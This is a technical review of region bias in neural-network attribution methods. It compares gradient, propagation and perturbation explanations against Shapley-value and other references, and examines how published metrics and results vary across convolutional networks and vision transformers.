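# Region bias in attribution methods: how gradient, propagation and perturbation explanations favour some parts of an input, and how this changes with the network

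## What is an attribution map, and when is it biased toward a region?

Attribution methods explain a neural network's output by scoring each part of its input. For an image classifier, which computes one score per category, an attribution method gives each pixel in a photograph a number for how much it contributed to the score for, say, "wolf". Software usually draws these numbers over the photograph as a heatmap. Engineers use heatmaps to check whether a classifier relies on the animal or on the snow behind it, but this check is reliable only if the heatmap is accurate. Many methods have region bias, meaning that they systematically give too much or too little credit to certain places, such as the centre of the image, its dark areas or a regular grid of pixels.

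A heatmap for "wolf" may be brightest in the middle of the picture simply because the wolf is there. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so the subjects in training images tend to be centred too. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a classifier that could not use the bottom 24% of any image. It still picked the right one of 1,000 categories 66.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the same network without the restriction. They explain the small drop in accuracy by the centring of pictures in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

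The middle of the map can also score highly for reasons unrelated to a wolf. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that untrained convolutional networks produce centre-heavy maps, even on random inputs. The paper traces the effect to common design choices in these networks and finds it largely absent in other designs. The attribution method's arithmetic may also contribute. Some methods multiply each score by the pixel's brightness, so a bright subject scores higher than a dark background even where the network is equally sensitive to both.

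These causes also combine, as when the training data affect the network and the network in turn affects the map. In *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021), networks trained only on centred objects produced very different maps when the object was at the edge of the picture, while networks trained on objects near the edges did not.

### Scores for pixels

An attribution map is an array $a_1, \dots, a_d$ that scores each input part's contribution to $f(x)$, the number being explained, which is usually the classifier's raw score for one category. The parts $x_1, \dots, x_d$ can be pixels, square patches, superpixels (irregular patches of similar neighbouring pixels) or, in text, tokens (words or pieces of words). *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the term for everything that other papers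 call saliency maps or importance maps.

The trouble lies in the word "contribution", which has no single meaning. The simplest reading is sensitivity. The plain gradient scores each pixel by the derivative of the output,

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

often with the sign dropped. It measures how fast the category's score would change if pixel $i$ became very slightly brighter and every other pixel stayed as it was. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero, because the output may have levelled off at that point.

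The Shapley value reads "contribution" as the difference a part makes when it joins the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all parts and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output when part $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the parts are added in random order, so the sum is the average effect of adding $i$ over all orders. The formula comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal credit, a part that never changes the output gets none, and the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits for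 each game.

A classifier cannot run on an image with missing pixels, so "absent" pixels have to be replaced with values from a baseline, often a black, grey or blurred image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, shows how much the result depends on the baseline, using the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, changing either input alone leaves the output at 0. Whichever input changes second adds 1, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first input is already at its final value, so the second gets all the credit. The plain gradient uses no baseline and is 1 for both inputs. All three results are correct, but they measure different things.

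Exact Shapley values also take too much computation for images. The formula requires the network's output for all $2^d$ subsets. Sarpong and Commey consider this infeasible beyond about 20 parts, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176. In practice, researchers average over randomly drawn orders and accept some sampling error.

### The methods, in families

Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to the input. The plain gradient is this derivative itself, and gradient times input multiplies it by each pixel's value. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from the baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value.

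Propagation methods start at the output and pass credit back through the layers by modified rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) splits each unit's credit among its inputs according to how much each contributed, so the total stays constant from layer to layer. Guided backpropagation follows the ordinary gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU, the step in many networks that sets negative numbers to zero. DeepSHAP passes back differences from a baseline, using rules that approximate Shapley values.

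Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes, so they need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. LIME hides random sets of superpixels, fits a linear model to the resulting scores, and uses the model's coefficients as the map. Sampled SHAP estimates Shapley values from random subsets or orderings of the input features.

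Grad-CAM also uses gradients, but it works on a late layer of the network. It weights that layer's outputs by their average gradients, adds up the weighted outputs and enlarges the coarse result to the size of the image.

Attribution methods define "contribution" in many different ways, so disagreement between them is normal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that any one method is biased.

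### The parts of the networks

Whether a bias appears often depends on a few components of the network. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. These sums form a feature map. A layer has many filters, and each produces its own map. Stride is how far the filter moves at each step, and a stride of two halves the width and height of the map. Pooling also shrinks a map, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small window.

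A 3 by 3 filter cannot be centred on the outermost pixels of an image, so an image 224 pixels wide yields a feature map 222 wide. Designers avoid this loss with padding, which surrounds each map with extra values, usually zeros. *Same* padding adds just enough to keep the output as large as the input, which matters in networks with dozens of layers. The network still processes the border differently from the interior. *Convolution can incur foveation effects* (Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues, 2021) notes that the affected pixels have fewer ways to contribute to the computation than central ones, and that the choice of padding can remove the difference or make it worse.

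The receptive field of a unit is the set of input pixels that can influence it. Two stacked layers of 3 by 3 filters give a field of 5 by 5, and the field keeps growing with depth. *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* cites an earlier finding that influence within the field follows a bell shape, strong in the middle and weak toward the edges.

Three more components appear only in some networks. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps with its mean. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, which gives credit a second path back through the network. A patch token is a small square of the image turned into a list of numbers.

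AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and VGG are the older convolutional networks. AlexNet begins with large filters and a stride of four. VGG16, the common version of VGG, stacks 3 by 3 filters in five blocks, each followed by max pooling. Both networks end in three dense layers, the first of which has separate weights for each position in the last feature maps. ResNet added skip connections, shrinks its maps mostly by strided convolution, and ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer. The vision transformer cuts the image into patch tokens, often 16 pixels on a side, and mixes information among all of them by attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens' content. Its attention layers use no sliding filters or zero padding. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is still convolutional but borrows from the vision transformer. Its first layer cuts the image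 into non-overlapping squares of 4 by 4 pixels, and later layers use wide filters.

### Bias is a departure from a reference

A map can give too much credit to the centre only in comparison with some standard for how much the centre should get. That standard is the reference. Let $r_i(x)$ be the reference score for part $i$, on the same scale as the map's score $a_i(x)$, and let $R$ be a region. The bias for that region is then

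$$B(R) = \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\,\sum_{i \in R} \bigl(a_i(x) - r_i(x)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over many inputs. A positive value is bias toward the region, a negative value bias away from it. The region can be a fixed place, such as a corner or every second column, or a kind of place that moves from image to image, such as the dark pixels or small objects. If the map and the reference distribute the same total, an excess in one region means a shortage somewhere else.

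Averaging the maps over inputs removes random noise. A gradient map of a single photograph is often speckled with bright dots that mean little. Dots that fall in different places each time average out, while dots that keep falling on the same pixels remain in the average and are a bias.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested this on text. They trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, to classify strings of 20 random tokens, including one dataset that contained only periods and commas. Because the labels were also random, the models had nothing to learn and scored at chance level. For each of 1,000 test strings, they recorded the position with the highest attribution score, and they repeated the whole experiment with ten random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a network's initial weights). They then simulated ten explainers that pick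 positions at random, and repeated this simulation 1,000 times. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the real runs differed from one another more than the simulated ones did, so picking positions at random could not account for the patterns.

That test measures how much the ten runs differ from each other, so it would barely detect a preference that all of them shared equally. Kamp and colleagues therefore also pooled the runs and measured how far the pooled distribution was from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ModernBERT on periods and commas, the distance was 0.66 with the plain gradient and 0.07 with LIME. Both methods were applied to the same networks and strings, so the network alone cannot explain a gap that large. The distance also depends on the model. On a dataset of unique punctuation marks, the plain gradient scored 0.44 with BERT and 0.05 with ModernBERT,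 so a figure for the gradient's bias would be almost meaningless here without naming the network.

### When the network really uses the region

An attribution map that favours one region can be correct. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption in the bottom left corner. The experimenters control how often the caption is wrong. If it is always right, it is the easiest cue available and a network will probably rely on it, so a faithful map should be bright in that corner. If the captions are worthless as cues, the same bright corner would be an error of the method. The two maps can look identical, and Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that we cannot tell by looking at a map whether the method has failed or has revealed that the network relies on a cue it shouldn't.

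A map that outlines the object neatly can be wrong, because the network may have used the background. Attribution can also favour conspicuous features. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on images with no watermark, a watermark tied to the category, or a watermark that was pure noise. They found that attribution depended more on a feature's visual prominence than on its usefulness for the task.

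A network's design, as well as its data, can make it rely on a particular region. AdaSpot, a system for finding brief events in sports video, uses a map of its own activations to choose which part of each frame to process at high resolution. *AdaSpot* (2026) reports that zero padding weakened the activations near the border, and the system avoided regions at the frame's edge even when the tennis ball was there. Padding with repeated border values removed the problem. A centre-heavy attribution map of the zero-padded version would correctly reflect the network's own preference, which reduces its accuracy.

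Intervening on the region itself distinguishes the two cases. *ConwayNet* (2026) compares a plain convolutional network for handwritten digits with one that has lateral inhibition, a rule by which neighbouring units suppress each other. The plain network's gradient maps put 13% of their total on background at least three pixels away from the digit, compared with 1% for the network with lateral inhibition. When noise was added to that background, the plain network's accuracy was 86.2%, while the other's stayed at 98.2%. The plain network therefore did respond to the empty background, and its maps correctly reflected this. "Method bias" is the part of a map's excess attribution to a region that the network's dependence on that region does not explain.

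### Four references and what they assume

Shapley values are the most general reference, because they exist for every network and every input. Zhang and colleagues treat them as the ground truth for a pixel's contribution and fill in absent pixels with the average colour. Using this reference means accepting Shapley's four conditions and assuming that the fill is neutral. The second assumption is harder to accept, because a photograph with half its pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's output may reflect the grey pixels themselves. An alternative is to average over plausible contents for the hidden pixels, but this gives the same values only when the parts are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. The estimates also have sampling error. Zhang and colleagues drew 100 samples per image for larger photographs, and they compared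 averages over groups of pixels because the estimates for single pixels were too noisy.

If the network cannot use a region, the reference there is exactly zero, and no sampling is needed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues created such a region, which they call a dead zone, in a network modelled on VGG16. The last feature maps have 14 rows, and the team fixed at zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows to the first dense layer. The dead zone covers only the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, less than nine fourteenths, because the receptive fields of the other five feature-map rows extend below the cut. Shapley's third condition also requires zero there, so the two references agree for any baseline. A dead zone can reveal credit that should not exist but not credit that is missing, and it requires a specially built network.

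Other tests instead paste an irrelevant object into the images and assume that the network ignores it. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee this, since networks do learn irrelevant things. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) partly addresses this objection. It treats the absolute importance of a feature as unknown, and varies how often the feature occurs in the training data so that it should matter more to one network than to another. This only ranks the networks by how much the feature should matter to them, which is enough to catch some attribution mistakes but not to measure how large they are.

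An even spread is the natural reference when the data carry no information about position, as in the strings of random punctuation. Using it also assumes that the network has no preference of its own. Random labels do not ensure this, because BERT and ModernBERT had already learned from large bodies of ordinary text. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their distance from the even spread mixes the model's bias with the method's. On natural text the reference is not valid, because informative words do not fall evenly across a sentence. For a second experiment, on detecting statements of cause and effect, the team made it valid again by joining three sentences into one text and using all six orders, so that the most informative sentence came first, second and third equally often. Ordinary photographs, with their centred subjects, would need similar shuffling before an even spread became a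 fair expectation.

The fourth reference is an untrained network, an idea that goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They compared the maps of trained networks with maps made after randomising the weights, and found that some methods gave results independent of both the model and the data. A map that stays the same after randomisation cannot be evidence of what the network learned. However, using the untrained map as a standard for region bias assumes that random weights are neutral, and they are not. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, a random convolutional network with only a trained linear layer on top reaches 4% accuracy on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. In ConwayNet's digit experiments, the untrained plain network already had about 12 times as much gradient per pixel on the object as off it, and training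 reduced the ratio to about 3. If a region is bright in both the trained and untrained maps, this rules out learning as the cause, but the network's design, the attribution method and the content of the images are all still possible causes.

### Toward or away

Several published measures do not distinguish too much credit from too little. Zhang and colleagues take the absolute difference between a map and the Shapley values, which discards the sign of the error. They also compute it over each map's highest-scoring or lowest-scoring pixels, regardless of position, so it measures distortion without showing where in the input it occurs. Kamp and colleagues measure how far the distribution over token positions is from an even spread, but not which positions are favoured. This distance is the same for a method that always picks the first token and one that always picks the last, so distinguishing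 them requires a plot of the distribution.

A claim that a method favours the centre or disfavours dark areas needs a signed measure such as $B(R)$, whose sign gives the direction of the bias. The sign of a pixel's score instead shows whether that pixel counted for or against the category. Large positive and negative scores within a region can cancel, so a study of maps with both has to state whether it sums the raw scores or their absolute values.

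ConwayNet divides the gradient per pixel on the object by the gradient per pixel off it, then takes the logarithm of that ratio. The result is positive when the object has the larger gradient per pixel and negative when the background does. By this measure, the plain network favoured the background on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. An unsigned distance would have shown a large effect, but not which region was favoured.

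## How far do the methods depart from Shapley values, and does the network matter?

On a linear model, several methods return exactly the Shapley values. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, adding an input changes the output by the same amount whichever other inputs are present, so its Shapley value is its weight times its difference from the baseline. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) proves that with a baseline of zero, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (the propagation method behind DeepSHAP) all return this value. Any disagreement comes from the non-linear steps of a network.

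One ReLU unit is enough to produce it. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point $(1,1)$, with the baseline $(0,0)$. The output is 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley value splits the credit evenly, as it did for the product $x_1 x_2$ in the previous section. Occlusion removes one input at a time, and each removal reduces the output to zero, so the credits add up to twice the output. Gradient times input multiplies each input by its slope at $(1,1)$, which gives credits of 2 and 1. Integrated gradients uses the same slopes, but the unit is active only on the last third of the path from the baseline, so the credits are a third as large. DeepLIFT divides the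 change in output in proportion to what each input adds to the weighted sum, which here gives the same credits as integrated gradients.

These methods can depart from Shapley values even when they are calculated correctly. Integrated gradients, for example, computes Aumann-Shapley values, a version of the Shapley value for games with infinitely many players who each contribute almost nothing. Ancona and colleagues consider it unclear how well that assumption suits a network with a limited number of inputs, some of which matter a lot. DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values one layer at a time and combines the layers by the chain rule. Its results can be far from the true Shapley values because the chain rule does not hold for them in general.

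Ancona and colleagues measured how far attribution methods depart from Shapley values on three small networks. The first predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 measurements, few enough that they could compute exact Shapley values by running the network 262,144 times per patient record. The others were a convolutional network for DNA sequences of 200 letters and LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, for handwritten digits. On the digits, gradient and propagation methods gave noisier maps than perturbation methods, and occlusion gave some areas of the image too much or too little attribution. The ranking of the methods also changed with the network. On the DNA task, a mixture of two DeepLIFT rules, chosen layer by layer, came closest to Shapley values among the gradient and propagation methods.

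Sampling the Shapley values for 50 digit images took about six million network runs and four hours. A digit image has 784 pixels, and a 224 by 224 photograph has 64 times as many.

### Comparing groups of pixels

In the same year, Zhang and colleagues reduced this cost by comparing averages over groups of pixels. The procedure starts from the attribution map under test. It ranks the pixels by their scores and takes a set $S$ of the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, or of the lowest-scoring. Many methods give only relative scores, so the metric divides the map $a$ by its norm $\|a\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared scores. It divides the sampled Shapley values $\hat\phi$ by their own norm, averages both over $S$ and takes the size of the difference:

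$$M = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\;\left|\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\left(\frac{\hat\phi_i}{\|\hat\phi\|}-\frac{a_i}{\|a\|}\right)\right|\;\right].$$

The outer average runs over images $I$. A score of zero means that the map and the Shapley values give the group the same average credit.

The saving comes from the way independent errors cancel. Each sample adds pixel $i$ to a random set of other pixels and records the change in output. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that change. The mean of $m$ independent samples has variance $\sigma^2/m$. If the errors of different pixels are also independent and have the same variance, then

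$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i\right)=\frac{1}{|S|^2}\cdot|S|\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{m}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m|S|}.$$

Estimating a single pixel's Shapley value this precisely would take $m|S|$ samples. The top 10% of a 224 by 224 image contains about 5,000 pixels, so 100 samples per pixel give the group average the precision of 500,000 samples for one pixel. The attribution map, not the sampled Shapley values, determines $S$. This matters because choosing the pixels with the highest sampled values would favour those whose sampling errors happened to be positive, and these errors would not cancel.

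The independence assumption is doubtful. Pixels in a photograph interact, and an estimator that uses the same random orders for all of them gives them correlated errors. If the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance is $\frac{\sigma^2}{m|S|}\bigl(1+(|S|-1)\rho\bigr)$. For 5,000 pixels, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance about 51 times what the simple formula gives. A negative correlation makes it smaller. Zhang and colleagues do not report the correlation.

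The metric can miss errors that cancel within the group of pixels it scores, as an image of four pixels shows. Suppose the Shapley values are $(3,1,0,0)$ and a method returns $(1,3,0,0)$, swapping the two pixels that matter. Both arrays have norm $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$. The top 25% of the map is the second pixel alone. Its normalised credit is $3/3.16=0.95$ in the map and $1/3.16=0.32$ in the Shapley values, so the gap is 0.63. The top 50% contains both swapped pixels, whose credits add up to 4 in either array, so the gap is 0 although the map is still wrong. For this reason, scores tend to fall as the group grows, and the results for 10% are the most informative.

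### Scores on convolutional networks

Zhang and colleagues trained LeNet and four ResNets, with 20 to 56 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten categories. They trained AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on objects cropped from Pascal VOC 2012 photographs. They estimated the Shapley values using 1,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 100 on VOC. The table gives the gaps for two of the VOC networks, where a smaller gap means the method is closer to the Shapley values.

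| Method | VGG-16, top 10% | VGG-16, bottom 10% | ResNet-50, top 10% | ResNet-50, bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.0046 | 0.0029 | not run | not run |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.0056 | 0.0087 | 0.0063 | 0.0085 |
| Gradient times input | 0.0066 | 0.0077 | 0.0073 | 0.0082 |
| Plain gradient | 0.0076 | 0.0087 | 0.0077 | 0.0083 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.0077 | 0.0040 | 0.0074 | 0.0084 |
| LIME | 0.0086 | 0.0058 | 0.0088 | 0.0043 |

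Zhang and colleagues conclude that LRP was the least biased method on LeNet, AlexNet and the VGGs, and that guided backpropagation and gradient times input were the least biased on the ResNets. The ResNet conclusion fits the middle of the range better than the ends. On ResNet-50, the two methods had gaps of 0.0017 and 0.0021 for the top 50%, compared with 0.0045 for LIME, but for the bottom 10% LIME's gap was about half of theirs.

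How much the network matters depends on the method. The plain gradient's top-10% gap stays between 0.0074 and 0.0079 on all five VOC networks. Depth also makes little difference within a network family. On CIFAR-10, the gap for gradient times input is 0.040 with 20 layers and 0.041 with 56. DeepSHAP's bottom-10% gap varies much more, from 0.0040–0.0044 on AlexNet and the VGGs to 0.0077–0.0084 on the two larger ResNets.

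Another measurement by Zhang and colleagues helps to explain that jump. They measured the distance between the normalised maps of each pair of methods, which is 0 for identical maps and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. The distance between DeepSHAP and gradient times input is 1.37 on VGG-16 but only 0.65 on ResNet-50. The two methods therefore produced rather similar maps on ResNet-50, and they got nearly the same scores. This does not hold for ResNets in general, since the distance is 1.41 on the CIFAR-10 ResNets.

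Zhang and colleagues say LIME's results vary because all pixels in a superpixel share one score and a CIFAR-10 image has room for only a few superpixels, so few pixels stand out from the rest. On ResNet-20, LIME has the smallest gap for the top 10%, at 0.027 against 0.040 to 0.048 for the other methods, but by far the largest for the top 90%, at 0.022 against about 0.003. In an even map of 1,024 pixels, every pixel has a normalised score of $1/32$, or 0.031, so LIME's nearly constant gap suggests that its maps were close to even. On ResNet-50, the large gap at the top and the small one at the bottom would fit maps with a few strongly positive superpixels and no equally negative ones.

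The comparison between networks has two gaps. The team did not run LRP on ResNets because it knew of no rules for some of their parts, so the method with the best results on VGG has no ResNet score. Grad-CAM has scores only on LeNet, AlexNet and the VGGs, and there the metric treats an inner feature map as if it were the input. A feature map has far fewer positions than the image has pixels, which by itself makes normalised scores larger, so Grad-CAM's 0.030 for the top 10% on VGG-16 is not necessarily worse than the other scores, even though it is several times larger. The tables also give no error bars, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

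### What a map of pure noise would score

Image size affects the scores in the same way. Dividing by the norm makes a typical pixel's score about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixels. If the VOC images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, their scores would be seven times smaller than those on CIFAR-10 for an equally good map. The plain gradient's top-10% gap is 0.053 on LeNet and 0.0074 on AlexNet, which is about 7.2 times smaller. The raw numbers are therefore not evidence that the methods come closer to Shapley values on one dataset than on the other.

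A map of random noise is a more useful baseline. In normally distributed noise, the top 10% of scores average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, and the norm of the map is about $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations. If the Shapley values in the group average roughly zero, the metric for such a map is about $1.75/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.055 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0078 at 224 by 224. On ResNet-50, the values for the plain gradient, gradient times input and DeepSHAP are all between 0.0073 and 0.0084 at both ends, so this metric hardly distinguishes them from noise.

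They may still be better than noise, because errors in the sampled Shapley values push the scores of good maps in the same direction. Averaging over $S$ cancels positive errors against negative ones, but the norm squares every error before adding it. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi\|^2=\|\phi\|^2+\frac{n\sigma^2}{m}.$$

The factor $n/m$ is about 1 on CIFAR-10 and about 500 on VOC at 224 by 224, because the larger images have more pixels and got fewer samples. Suppose the mean square of the noise in a pixel's estimate is nine times that of the true values. The norm is then about 3.2 times too large (a factor of $\sqrt{10}$), so the normalised Shapley values shrink to about a third of their proper size. Even a map of the exact Shapley values would show a gap equal to 68% of its own normalised average over $S$. Zhang and colleagues do not report $\sigma^2$, so the size of this effect in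 their results is unknown.

LRP scored clearly below the noise level on VGG-16, which may mean that its maps were accurate, or partly that they concentrated their credit on few pixels. In an image of 100 pixels where one pixel deserves all the credit, one map might give everything to a single wrong pixel, and another might divide it equally among ten wrong pixels. Both maps give the right pixel nothing, but for the top 10%, the gap is 0.10 for the concentrated map and 0.32 for the other, as long as the right pixel is not in that group.

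The distances between methods confirm that a low score does not guarantee a map close to the Shapley values. On VGG-16, LRP and guided backpropagation have the two smallest gaps for the top 10%, yet the distance between their maps is 1.53, more than the 1.41 between unrelated maps. By the triangle inequality, at least one of the two methods must be 0.77 or more away from the Shapley values on average, over half the distance between unrelated maps.

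The metric also mixes systematic errors with random ones. It takes the absolute value for each image before averaging, so an excess in one image cannot cancel a shortage in another. Selecting pixels by their own scores adds more random error, because some of the highest scores in a noisy map are high partly because of noise. The metric therefore measures total error at the extremes of a map, of which region bias is only one part.

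A small change would make it a test of region bias. The variance argument holds for any group of pixels chosen without using the sampled Shapley values, so $S$ could be the border of the image, every second column or all dark pixels. The difference would also have to keep its sign. However, the VOC experiments would be poorly suited to testing for centre bias, because cropping each photograph to its object removed most of the background.

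### Transformers

Nobody seems to have applied Zhang and colleagues' metric to vision transformers. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *HiLRP*, which extends LRP to transformers that shrink their token grid from stage to stage. They estimated Shapley values for superpixels in 50 images by sampling 64 random orders, then computed the rank correlation between these values and each method's map. A correlation of 1 means the same order of importance, and 0 means no relation.

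| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The three networks differ mainly in how their tokens exchange information. Swin limits attention to small windows, PVT reduces the number of tokens that attention compares, and EfficientViT replaces the usual attention weights with a linear formula that takes less compute. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image.

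Here the network can matter more than it did for any method in the 2019 tables. Grad-CAM is level with the best method on Swin but close to useless on EfficientViT, because, according to Nishankar and colleagues, linear attention leaves it no suitable final feature map. The 95% intervals are about ±0.06, so this drop is far outside the sampling error, but the differences between HiLRP and Grad-CAM on the other two networks are not. The plain gradient and integrated gradients stay below 0.3 on all three networks.

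These correlations are not directly comparable with the 2019 results because they compare rankings over superpixels, which suits a coarse map such as Grad-CAM's better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. The table also includes no convolutional network, so it cannot show whether methods depart further from Shapley values on transformers than on VGG or ResNet. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a wider benchmark, covers both kinds of network but uses other measures of quality. It finds that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers.

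Transformers make it easier to define an absent part. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) blocked attention to the hidden patches instead of filling them with a colour, so their content could not affect the prediction. With less than a quarter of the patches missing, predictions barely changed. With more missing, they drifted away from the predictions for the full image, unless the network was first fine-tuned on images with random patches hidden.

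The number of samples is also a problem. Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, a common sampling method, needed more than 100,000 samples per image to converge, although each image had only 196 patches. They therefore trained a second transformer to predict the Shapley values in one run, and estimated that it was as accurate as sampling with about 120,000 runs of the classifier. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that even on tabular data, sampling methods needed thousands of network runs to get fairly accurate values. The 100 samples per image used on VOC look few by comparison, even allowing for the averaging over groups.

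### Are Shapley values the right reference?

The main argument for using Shapley values as a reference is that they depend only on the function a network computes. If two networks with different layers give the same output for every possible input, their Shapley values are identical, but LRP and DeepLIFT can return different maps for them, as Ancona and colleagues point out. This difference cannot reflect how the output depends on the input, since that dependence is the same in both networks. Shapley values are therefore a valuable reference for studying how attribution changes with the network.

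*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, also appealed to human judgement. In one test, 30 people divided a sickness score between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 5 for either symptom alone but 2 for both together. A symptom adds 5 if it is counted first and subtracts 3 if it is counted second, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 1. Ancona and colleagues cite this work as evidence that Shapley values match intuition better than other methods. It is weak evidence about image classifiers, because people have no intuition about what a network does with tens of thousands of pixels. Zhang and colleagues reject human judgement as a test of whether a map reflects the network.

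Tests that remove parts of the input bear more directly on the network's behaviour. Covert and colleagues recorded the average probability of the correct category while deleting patches from the most to the least important. On ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, it was 0.69 with their Shapley estimates, 0.78 with LRP, 0.94 with Grad-CAM and 0.95 with a random order. A lower probability is better, so the Shapley estimates best identified the patches that mattered. The test favours Shapley values because they too measure the effect of removing parts, a connection Covert and colleagues acknowledge. The Shapley estimates and the deletion test also relied on the same fine-tuned classifier.

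Other comparisons partly agree. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that methods based on Shapley values did consistently well across its measures and datasets, followed by gradient methods. Approximating Shapley values does not guarantee the same success. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) found that DeepSHAP does not necessarily outperform methods that need less computation, which fits its mixed results in 2019. Zhang and colleagues present LRP outperforming DeepSHAP as a sign that their metric does not favour methods based on Shapley values. But DeepSHAP only approximates those values, so the result may just mean that it approximates them badly.

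*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes the strongest objection, a proof that for some functions, exact Shapley values give credit to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. Under the logic-based definition used in this work, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. For example, the function "$x_1$ or $x_2$" is 1 if at least one input is 1. At the point $(1,0)$, $x_1=1$ guarantees the output by itself and $x_2=0$ does not help guarantee it, so $x_2$ is irrelevant.

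If an absent input is instead equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output with nothing known is 3/4. Learning that $x_2=0$ lowers it to 1/2, but once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ makes no difference. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_2$ a Shapley value of $-1/8$ and $x_1$ a value of $3/8$.

Whether that is an error depends on what the credit should mean. The value $x_2=0$ does make an output of 1 less likely as long as $x_1$ is unknown, and a small negative credit describes this correctly. A defender can therefore argue that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this defence. It describes classifiers in which the largest Shapley value goes to an input that plays no part in any such explanation and is of no use for finding small changes that make the classifier fail (adversarial examples). It also argues that the usual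 justification for Shapley values includes a stronger claim, that an input without influence gets no credit.

The example also depends on what replaces an absent input. If the replacement is always 0 instead of an even chance of either value, $x_2$ is already at its baseline and gets zero credit, and $x_1$ gets all of it. Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed fill, which avoids the example's original result but has its own drawback. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found that with a single black baseline, dark pixels got little credit even where they mattered. This happened with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. Averaging over many training images as baselines gave the dark pixels much more credit. With an average-colour fill, pixels close to that colour should get too little credit instead, and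 a method with the same bias would appear unbiased on them.

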